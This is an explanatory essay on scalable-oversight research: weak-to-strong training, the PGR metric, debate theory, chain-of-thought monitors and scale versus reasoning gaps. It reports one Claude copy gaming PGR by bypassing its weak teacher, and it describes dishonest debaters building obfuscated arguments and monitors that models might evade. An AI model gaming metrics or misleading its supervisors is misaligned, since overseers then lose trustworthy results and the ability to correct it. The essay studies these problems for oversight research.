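# Scale gaps and training gaps in experiments on supervising stronger AI

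## How can anyone test the supervision of AI that does not exist yet?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Supervising a system means judging what it does and acting on that judgement, for instance by rewarding good answers during training or stopping work that has gone wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes its definition of scalable oversight from Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". No system yet does so on every kind of task, so researchers experiment on substitutes. They have a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one and measure the result.

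Developers now train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ordinary machine learning also relies heavily on labellers who are better at the task than the model that learns from their labels, as Ansh points out in a post on the forum LessWrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer could still rate the code, but the ratings would reward code that looks right, whether or not it is.

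Milder versions of this already occur. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had set the problems, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions. The problems had definite numerical answers and the experts were willing to redo their work, which made the mistakes easier to find. Training the model on the first marks would have penalised correct answers.

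Computer checking removes some of the burden. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows, but someone must still decide whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematicians asked. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs ran to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people needed to audit to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements contained 218 definitions written specifically for them, which only an expert can judge. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still disputing whether one of the ten statements meant what OpenAI claimed. The burden also grows with the number of results. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts on 372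 open problems, arguing that human attention is finite. They call the release "industrial pollution", a verdict one can reject while accepting that experts read at a fixed speed.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why supervision in this situation is hard to test directly: the supervisor has to sort a model's outputs into good and bad without access to the truth, and if nobody has the truth, nobody can score the supervisor either. Experimenters can get around this by choosing a task whose answers they know, hiding the answers from the supervisor, and using them for scoring at the end. A supervision experiment is a test of this sort, in which a less capable supervisor trains, judges or monitors a more capable model. It is a proxy that researchers can study now in place of the situation that worries them. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*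 (2026), the weak model represents the human overseers, and the strong model represents a future AI far more intelligent than they are.

The arrangement is cheap and quick because it needs no human participants and works with almost any pair of models. Its value depends on how closely a small model supervising a larger one resembles humans supervising stronger AI, and Leike cautions that humans differ from small models.

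### Training a strong model on weak labels

In the first form of the experiment, the weak supervisor acts as a teacher. Burns and colleagues set out a three-step procedure, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept.

1. Train a small model on correct answers, and record its score on the task. Then have it label fresh examples. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
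2. Train a large model on the weak labels, and record its score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at its best.

The second step might produce a model better than its teacher through elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. If the large model has already learned most of what the task requires, even faulty labels may be enough to show it which task its users want done. The danger is that it learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes instead.

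Success here means closing the distance between teacher and ceiling. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score after training on weak labels − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the strong model gets 72 percent after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The strong model has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

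Because PGR is a ratio, it discards the size of the errors. Each of the invented experiments below has a PGR of 0.6.

| Weak supervisor | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR | Answers still wrong | Shortfall from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 0.6 | 28% | 8 points |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 0.6 | 7% | 2 points |
| 20% | 56% | 80% | 0.6 | 44% | 24 points |

The fifth column is more useful than the fourth for deciding whether to rely on the model. PGR can also mislead in comparisons between strong models, because it depends on each model's ceiling. If the strong model in the first row were replaced by one with a ceiling of 90 percent that also reached 72 percent on weak labels, PGR would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, though the supervised model would be as accurate as before. PGR is also unstable when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the teacher scores 78 percent and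 the ceiling is 80 percent, a change of one percentage point in the supervised model's score moves PGR by 0.5.

PGR can also rise for reasons unrelated to supervision. Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 search for training methods that would raise PGR between two small open models. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days. The most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, and one copy exploited this by having the strong model pick that answer, which bypassed the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified the entry. It also tried the most effective legitimate method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, and found no statistically significant improvement.

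### Judging answers and watching work

In the second form, the weak model acts as a judge, reading stronger models' arguments and deciding which answer is right. Neither is trained in the process. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of this test on nine sets of two-answer questions. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers before the judge. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. On some tasks, the strong models had an article that the judge could not see, so the gap was partly in information. On others, both sides had the same material, and the gap was in ability.

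Experiments of this form measure success by the judge's accuracy against the known answers, compared with the same judge's accuracy without help. Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and the judge approves every answer, the judge is 90 percent accurate but catches no errors. Assessing the judge therefore also requires the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it approves, which in this example is 100 percent. Kenton and colleagues found a version of this problem when they let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. The strong models were not trained against the judge's verdicts, so these experiments don't show what a model would learn from a judge it can fool.

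In the third form, the weak model monitors the strong model's work and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The work may be a series of actions, such as edits to a program. It may also include the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor as an automated system that reads this text and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. They note that earlier studies mostly prompted less capable models to read it.

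A good monitor catches most of the bad runs and leaves the good ones alone. The right balance between the two depends on the consequences of an alarm. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the system can easily produce another attempt. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of models that oversee other models' work as it happens, counts false alarms against the supervisor's score. All the failing runs came from three weaker worker models and most of the successful runs came from a fourth, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising the worker's style and ignoring the work. But supervisors raised false alarms on 8 percent of the weaker workers' successful runs and 18 percent of the fourth model's, the reverse of what this shortcut would produce. The supervisors were not clearly weaker than the workers, though, so *ReplayRCA* tested monitoring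 without a definite capability gap.

Some researchers evaluate the text that a monitor has to read before they test what the monitor catches. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer. A perfectly legible trace can leave out the decisive step, and a complete trace can be in a language that the reader does not know. High scores on both scales show that an honest trace is usable, but not that a monitor would catch a model that was trying to evade it. Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for that.

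### Two ways to make the strong model stronger

Every form of the experiment needs one model that is more capable than another, and there are two main ways to get it.

The older way is more pretraining. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, developers feed it text and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next fragment of text a little better. More parameters let the model represent more patterns, more text supplies more patterns to represent, and more computing power pays for both. The prediction error, known as the loss, falls in a regular way as these inputs grow, a finding set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The usual form of the relation is

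L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing power (or of parameters or data), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, k is a constant and α says how fast the loss drops. The exponent is often small. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would remove only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and ten million times would remove about 55 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local description of experiments, since different ranges can have different slopes, and not as a theorem. A scale gap is a difference in capability that comes from these inputs, with the kind of training held the same. Burns and colleagues used models of this sort in 2023, spread over seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

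The newer method keeps the model the same size and trains it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result, and writes out its working and a final answer. If the answer passes the check, the model receives a reward, and training makes it more likely to write similar text. No human rates the working, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

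Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, showed how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without adding parameters. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to a simple format. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer throughout training, to hundreds or thousands of word fragments, as it began to check its steps and try alternatives.

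A reasoning gap is a difference in capability that comes from this kind of training. The stronger model has been trained differently and also uses more computation to answer each question. Released reasoning models also differ in other ways. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so Guo and colleagues built the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with further stages that included examples of conversational, human-like thinking. Comparing a released reasoning model with an ordinary one therefore rarely isolates the effect of RLVR.

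### Which gap should the proxy have?

A future AI will differ from a person in degree; for example, it may know more and make fewer mistakes. It will probably also differ in kind, reaching answers in different ways and tending to make different sorts of mistakes, although researchers disagree about what would make a difference qualitative. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run difference to span many abilities, including logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and want experiments to reflect that range.

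A scale gap gives a clean experiment because the two models share a training recipe and differ in scale. But that similarity may make the weaker model a worse proxy for human supervisors, who are not products of the same recipe. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that weak models may make different errors than humans do. They also warn that their strong models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, which may have made the models' abilities artificially easy to elicit.

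With a reasoning gap, the models also differ in method, because the strong model reaches its answer through a long search that the weak one may be unable to carry out or even follow. This kind of gap also more closely reflects how models have recently improved. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of that year's international scientific assessment, developers increasingly look for improvements from "post-training", the work done on a model after pretraining. However, a reasoning model and its weak supervisor may share the same pretraining, and so have more in common with each other than either has with a person.

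The cleanest test of whether the source of the gap matters would put the same weak supervisor over two strong models that score equally on a task, one made strong by scale and the other by reasoning training. If the supervisor does equally well with both, researchers could use whichever proxy is cheaper. If it does worse with one, results from the other could make researchers overconfident. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence comes from separate studies, which also differ in their tasks, supervisors and measures of success.

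## What would make a capability gap qualitative?

A gap between two systems is quantitative if the stronger one has more of something that the weaker one also has, and qualitative if it has something different. People use at least four criteria to draw this distinction, often without saying which.

- Cause: the gap is qualitative if a new kind of training produced it, and quantitative if developers did more of what they were already doing.
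- Shape: the gap is qualitative if capability jumps well above the level that earlier systems would have led people to expect, and quantitative if it stays on the trend.
- Remedy: the gap is qualitative if the supervisor could not check the stronger system's work even with far more time and money.
- Content: the gap is qualitative if the stronger system has abilities or concepts that the supervisor lacks altogether.

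The content and remedy criteria can disagree. A layperson who opens a paper on quantum field theory lacks the concepts in it, so the gap between reader and physicist is qualitative by content. It may be quantitative by remedy, since a capable reader could study for some years and then check the paper. Someone who has forgotten the twelve-digit combination of a safe understands combinations and lacks only one fact, so the gap is trivial by content. But trying every combination at one per second would take almost 32,000 years, so the gap is hopeless by remedy.

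### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge (1993) made this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, using the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that works like a human's but runs much faster. He thought that even such a mind would be hard to confine. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guards, a year of the prisoner's planning takes about half a minute of the guards' time. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring it first might change this. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that considering the strong kind was a better way to predict the future.

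The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, though it is not necessarily faster or better at tasks people can do. Bostrom compares this last kind of advantage to the differences between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a particular mental ability.

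Bostrom distinguished these kinds of superintelligence, but he also thought that each could eventually produce the others. A very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, so a gap that begins as a difference in speed could end as a difference in abilities.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people and machines could differ in kind. In passages of *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues from the universality of computers. A brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory, and people can extend both with pencil and paper or with machines. Suppose an AI understood something no human could. If the obstacle were speed or memory, people could remove it. Any other obstacle would mean that some part of the world was beyond human explanation, and Deutsch regards that idea as an appeal to the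 supernatural.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether these people could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they are held back by software, by which he means ideas, culture and interests that a person could in principle change. Patel thought a difference in mental power was the simpler explanation.

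A commenter on *Universal Explainers* raises a stronger objection for oversight, pointing out that a person with an endless notebook could work through an enormous calculation without understanding the result, which a supervisor needs to do. Deutsch's claim is also about what people could do in principle, and he grants that some problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. Even if people could eventually understand any concept, a supervisor has to reach a verdict in time to act on it.

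### Oversight as a matter of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes an AI that takes a great many actions. People would eventually understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they cannot spend that long on them all. Understanding an action here means being able to tell how good it is, which does not require knowing the best alternative. Shlegeris argues that this case is more central than the one discussions of scalable oversight usually imagine, in which an AI's actions have subtle properties that humans are unable to understand.

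Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of expert time to review a million changes to its software, or 36 seconds per change. If a hidden flaw takes ten hours to find, the experts could find it in any change they investigated fully, but they would have time to investigate only 1,000 of the million. Better oversight methods would let them catch subtler flaws in the same amount of time.

Shlegeris allows an exception for arbitrarily subtle actions. Checking one of these could cost more than the AI project's entire budget, at which point it no longer matters whether oversight is called too expensive or impossible. He expects the exception to matter less in practice, because he attributes much of the risk to early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. If a project spent its whole budget on checking one dangerous action by such a system, it would probably understand that action.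 His conclusion depends on this forecast, because more of a system's actions could fall under the exception as its abilities further exceed those of its supervisors.

If cost is the main problem, it matters how many judgements training requires. Shlegeris suggests that larger models might learn more from each example during reinforcement learning, in which case developers could collect fewer judgements and spend much more on each. He also separates throughput, the number of judgements a budget buys, from latency, the wait for each one. If an AI agent has to stop until each judgement arrives, a slow reviewer is of little use, even if its judgements are excellent.

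Another way to save money is to have people review only the design decisions and contracts that software must satisfy, while machines check each change against them. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes this because the decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. People would still have to understand the decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts both understanding and resources as parts of an organisation's capacity for oversight. A company can add resources by hiring more reviewers, but if a decision depends on a concept that no human has yet formed, no reviewer it hires will already understand it.

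### Debate with a judge who is short of time

The theory of AI debate gives the cost argument a mathematical form. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers long computations in which some steps need human judgement. For example, a researcher might ask an AI to review the literature on caffeine and learning, excluding any study with clear methodological flaws. People have to decide whether a flaw is clear. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question in a single step. It assumes that the debaters have learned to predict the oracle's answers, and it counts only the judge's questions to real people as a cost.

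*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, sets out the simplest protocol.

1. Debater A writes out every step of the computation, including predictions of what a human would say.
2. Debater B points to one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking for at most one human judgement. If the step is wrong, B wins. If it is right, A wins.

B can win by pointing to any place where A has cheated, but has no such place to point to if A has been honest. The judge needs only one human answer, whether the computation has a hundred steps or a hundred million.

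The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the original 2018 theory of debate, the debaters had unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In the newer theory, for a computation that takes time T and memory S, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem. The judge needs time proportional to S log T and a constant number of human judgements. The honest debater can win within this time even if the opponent has unlimited time.

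*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge must read. For a computation of m elementary logical operations, log₂(m) + 3 bits are enough. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. The judge reads log₂(m) bits to learn which operation debater B disputes, one bit for the result debater A claimed there, and two for the inputs. The debaters are again all-powerful, and the count does not measure how hard each bit is to judge.

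In a comment on Shlegeris's post, a co-author of the 2023 paper describes it as being about "the purest quantitative situation for debate". The judge lacks only time, because the theory assumes that a person could judge every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this assumption as a key limitation. The debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked through careful analysis, perhaps a very great deal of it.

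### Flaws that neither debater can find

A strong model may not reason in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a partial answer. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held principle in computer science, a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so n steps become at most some fixed power of n. A version of the AI's reasoning in human-sized steps should therefore exist, but it could be far too long to write down. Even if the number of steps is only squared, a million steps become a trillion. In principle that is a difference of amount, but the supervisor still has work that nobody can feasibly check, as in Shlegeris's exception.

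Researchers designed recursive debate to avoid writing out an entire argument. Debater A splits a claim into a few smaller claims, B disputes one of them, A splits that one further, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The judge sees only one path through an enormous argument. This works only if B knows which of the smaller claims is false.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

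Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a standard test that quickly shows this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below X and that there is no factor above X. At least one part is false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably answer that question for every X could find a factor in about a thousand answers by repeatedly halving the range, and no published method can factor a number of this size.

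Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, because the judge might learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find the factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which could be just as long and could also collapse if a single step was wrong. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After ten independent choices, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, but the opponent still doesn't know which are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct these arguments for every physics question they were studying.

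Random checks help only against some arguments. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study the more favourable case of robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. A false result then requires many false answers. If at least 5 percent must be false, 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues remove the need for a second debater by combining such checks with cryptographic methods that verify the rest of the computation. No such method can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer.

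*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's job from finding the false claim to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. The first debater then has to show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. A flaw that nobody can find no longer helps the dishonest side. However, the protocol cannot distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are delicate, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts would overturn the conclusion, so it rejects both. A supervisor who relies on it therefore avoids accepting false claims but cannot accept some true ones. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which a revised definition of delicacy has fixed.

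Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscation as a "quantitative limitation", but it can begin with a lack of concepts. An expert's concepts make an argument short. Someone who lacks them cannot follow the short argument, and a version in simpler terms may be so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it.

### How experimenters make a supervisor weak

In a supervision experiment, experimenters choose how to handicap the supervisor. They can use a model with fewer parameters, as Burns and colleagues did, or hide information from it, as Kenton and colleagues did by letting only the debaters read the article. They can also withhold tools such as a calculator or web search, make the supervisor answer without writing out its reasoning, or pick a model with lower benchmark scores. These handicaps look quite different under the four criteria.

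| Handicap | Cause | Shape | Remedy | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | More or less of the same training | Usually on the trend, though single skills may jump | Uncertain: extra time helps only if the model can use it | May lack facts, skills or concepts |
| Hidden information | No difference in training needed | All or nothing for each hidden fact | Access closes the gap; more thought may not | Lacks facts, but not concepts |
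| No tools | No difference in training needed | Depends on the tool | Time can replace a calculator, but not a web search | Usually has the same concepts |
| No written reasoning | No difference in training needed | Can shrink gradually as the supervisor writes more | Room to write may close the gap | Has the same knowledge |
| Lower benchmark scores | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Hidden information is the handicap most like the forgotten combination. The supervisor could easily understand the article by reading it, but can't work out what it says just by thinking. Hiding the article is therefore a reasonable way to simulate supervising an AI that has read a million documents, but a poor way to simulate supervising one whose concepts people do not share.

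A ban on written reasoning is closer to Shlegeris's picture of a reviewer in a hurry. In *ReplayRCA*, the two supervisors that prevented the most damage also reasoned the most per check. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 5,900 word fragments per check, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, wrote about 8,700. GPT-6.1 Sol, which prevented less, wrote about 1,000 even at its highest effort setting. This suggests that a supervisor can make up for some weakness by thinking longer, but the models also differed in size and training. A firmer test would vary the length of reasoning within a single model.

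Benchmark scores measure the gap between two models but not its cause. Suppose two supervisors each score 60 percent, one because it makes careless mistakes and the other because it never learned part of the subject. A second attempt would help the careless one but do little for the other.

### Is size quantitative and reasoning training qualitative?

Scale gaps are quantitative and reasoning gaps are qualitative when classified by cause, because a larger model comes from more of the same training, while a reasoning model comes from an additional kind of training. The other criteria do not separate the two as neatly.

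Developers can also vary the amount of reasoning training by changing the number of steps, the number of problems, or how much the model can write before it answers. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have stopped its training early to get a model somewhere between the base model and the finished one. Experimenters can therefore make a reasoning gap as small as they like. As with a gap in size, a supervisor might cope with a small reasoning gap and fail with a large one.

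Size can bring new abilities. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom observes that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, and compares human achievements with those of other apes. The example is only suggestive, because it mixes a change in size with a change in design. But arithmetic shows how steady improvement could also bring new abilities. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent.

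| Chance that a step is right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When a task takes many steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90 percent to nearly 100 can raise the rate of completed tasks from almost nothing. The gap between the same models can therefore look abrupt or gradual, depending on whether one counts completed tasks or correct steps. The same arithmetic applies to reasoning training, which could make each step more reliable by teaching a model to check its work.

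The content criterion does not settle whether a gap is qualitative either, since researchers dispute whether RLVR creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Remedy matters most for oversight because it concerns whether anyone could check the work, but it depends on the task and the budget as well as on the two models. Cause is the only one of the four that experimenters can choose before they have results.

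The working definitions therefore classify gaps by cause. A scale gap comes from differences in parameters, data and pretraining compute, and a reasoning gap comes from training a model to reason at length. The clearest example of a reasoning gap is between the same model before and after this training, because the number of parameters doesn't change. Two models that differ in both size and reasoning training have a mixed gap, and an experiment on them alone cannot show which difference made the supervisor fail.

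## What happens when the gap comes from scale?

A developer that trains the same kind of model at many sizes can produce almost pure scale gaps. OpenAI had done this with its GPT-4 family by December 2023, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their experiments. They used base models, which have been through pretraining but no further training. OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until nine months later.

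### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues chose three kinds of task. For language, they took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, and turned every item into a yes-or-no question. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score 50 percent. For chess, the models had to name the best first move in a puzzle. They had seen many chess games in pretraining, but the players in those games did not always make the best move. For reward modelling, a step in RLHF, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers normally use such predictions as rewards when they train an assistant, but this experiment measured only their accuracy.

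Training followed the three steps described earlier. On the language tasks, the small model's labels were probabilities, such as 70 percent yes, rather than a plain yes or no.

The large model ended up more accurate than its supervisor in nearly every pairing. But PGR, the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling that the training closed, varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger strong model, same supervisor | What raised PGR most |
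|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest models | PGR rises | Rewarding the strong model's confidence |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 across small gaps | PGR falls | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | Extra training on unrated conversations |

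On the language tasks, PGR fell when the gap widened because the supervisor was weaker, and rose when it widened because the student was stronger. Changes in the student are the better guide to future oversight, because models will improve while people stay about as capable as they are now.

By that standard the chess results are discouraging. With the smallest supervisors, students of every size reached about the same accuracy, although the larger ones had much higher ceilings. Some large models solved fewer puzzles after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they had with no extra training. Results were also poor on reward modelling, the task closest to what developers do when they align a model.

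### Helping the strong model to disagree

Plain training rewards the strong model for agreeing with its supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this with a confidence loss, which also rewards the strong model for trusting its own answers. Training minimises

L = (1 − α) · CE(strong model's answer, weak label) + α · CE(strong model's answer, the same answer rounded to yes or no)

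where CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as a predicted probability moves away from its target. The weight α rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two predictions. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of a yes at 80 percent, while the strong model leans towards no. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20 percent. Training then makes the strong model more confident in no, whereas plain training would have pushed it towards yes.

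This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. A GPT-2-level supervisor could bring GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. When the gap was small, the method helped little or did slight harm. This makes sense because a model should favor its own answers over its supervisor's only if it is usually right when the two disagree.

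The method also relies on knowing what proportion of the answers should be yes, which a real supervisor may not know. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they could set the rounding threshold to count half of the answers in each batch as yes. Someone reviewing a long program has no such proportion to use, and Burns and colleagues consider this technique practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

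A different remedy, bootstrapping, helped in chess. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models in the chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the strong model on chatbot conversations, without showing it the human ratings, raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining alone does not make comparing answers prominent enough in the model for weak labels to bring it out.

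### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

These results depend partly on how bad the strong students were at copying their small supervisors. The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did. This may be one reason PGR on language tasks rose with student size.

Burns and colleagues warn that human supervisors may not get the same result. Future models will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and could become very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human labels might then just give the answers people would give.

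A rerun of the language experiment tested how much this could matter by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. The supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's ability were unchanged, but copying the supervisor became trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, because training questions do not usually include the supervisor's answer, but it shows that PGR can fall nearly to zero while the capability gap stays the same.

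Burns and colleagues therefore expect that if two strong models perform a task equally well, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor will learn less well from weak labels. A comparison of scale gaps and reasoning gaps could then find a difference between a large model and a reasoning model with matched performance simply because one predicts its supervisor's mistakes more easily.

The number of labels also affects the result. In theory, plain training on unlimited data should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had gone through the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled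 examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even across a large gap. Two studies of the same gap could therefore get different results because one used more labels.

Pretraining on human work may also have made the experiments too easy, since GPT-4 had probably seen science questions much like those in the tests, and people's answers to them. A superhuman model may learn its most important abilities without such examples. Burns and colleagues expected it to acquire some of them through methods such as reinforcement learning, and thought these might be harder to bring out. They said in 2023 that they would update the experiment if pretrained language models stopped being the dominant kind, so their results are a weaker guide to models that get much of their ability from reasoning training.

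"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether weak labels can bring out an ability when pretraining contained no answers. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs for two DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. Both students beat AlexNet's accuracy of 56.6 percent. The smaller one reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7, and the larger one reached 64.2 against a ceiling of 74.9. The larger model recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling (a PGR of 0.42, against 0.58 for the smaller model) because its ceiling was so much higher. People do this task easily, so the result provides little evidence about abilities that people lack.

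### Smaller gaps between open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) as the student. The student was 16 times larger, and the two models also came from different developers and had different training data. On four datasets, every model was almost perfect, which left too little room to show a difference. PGR was positive on all 21 others.

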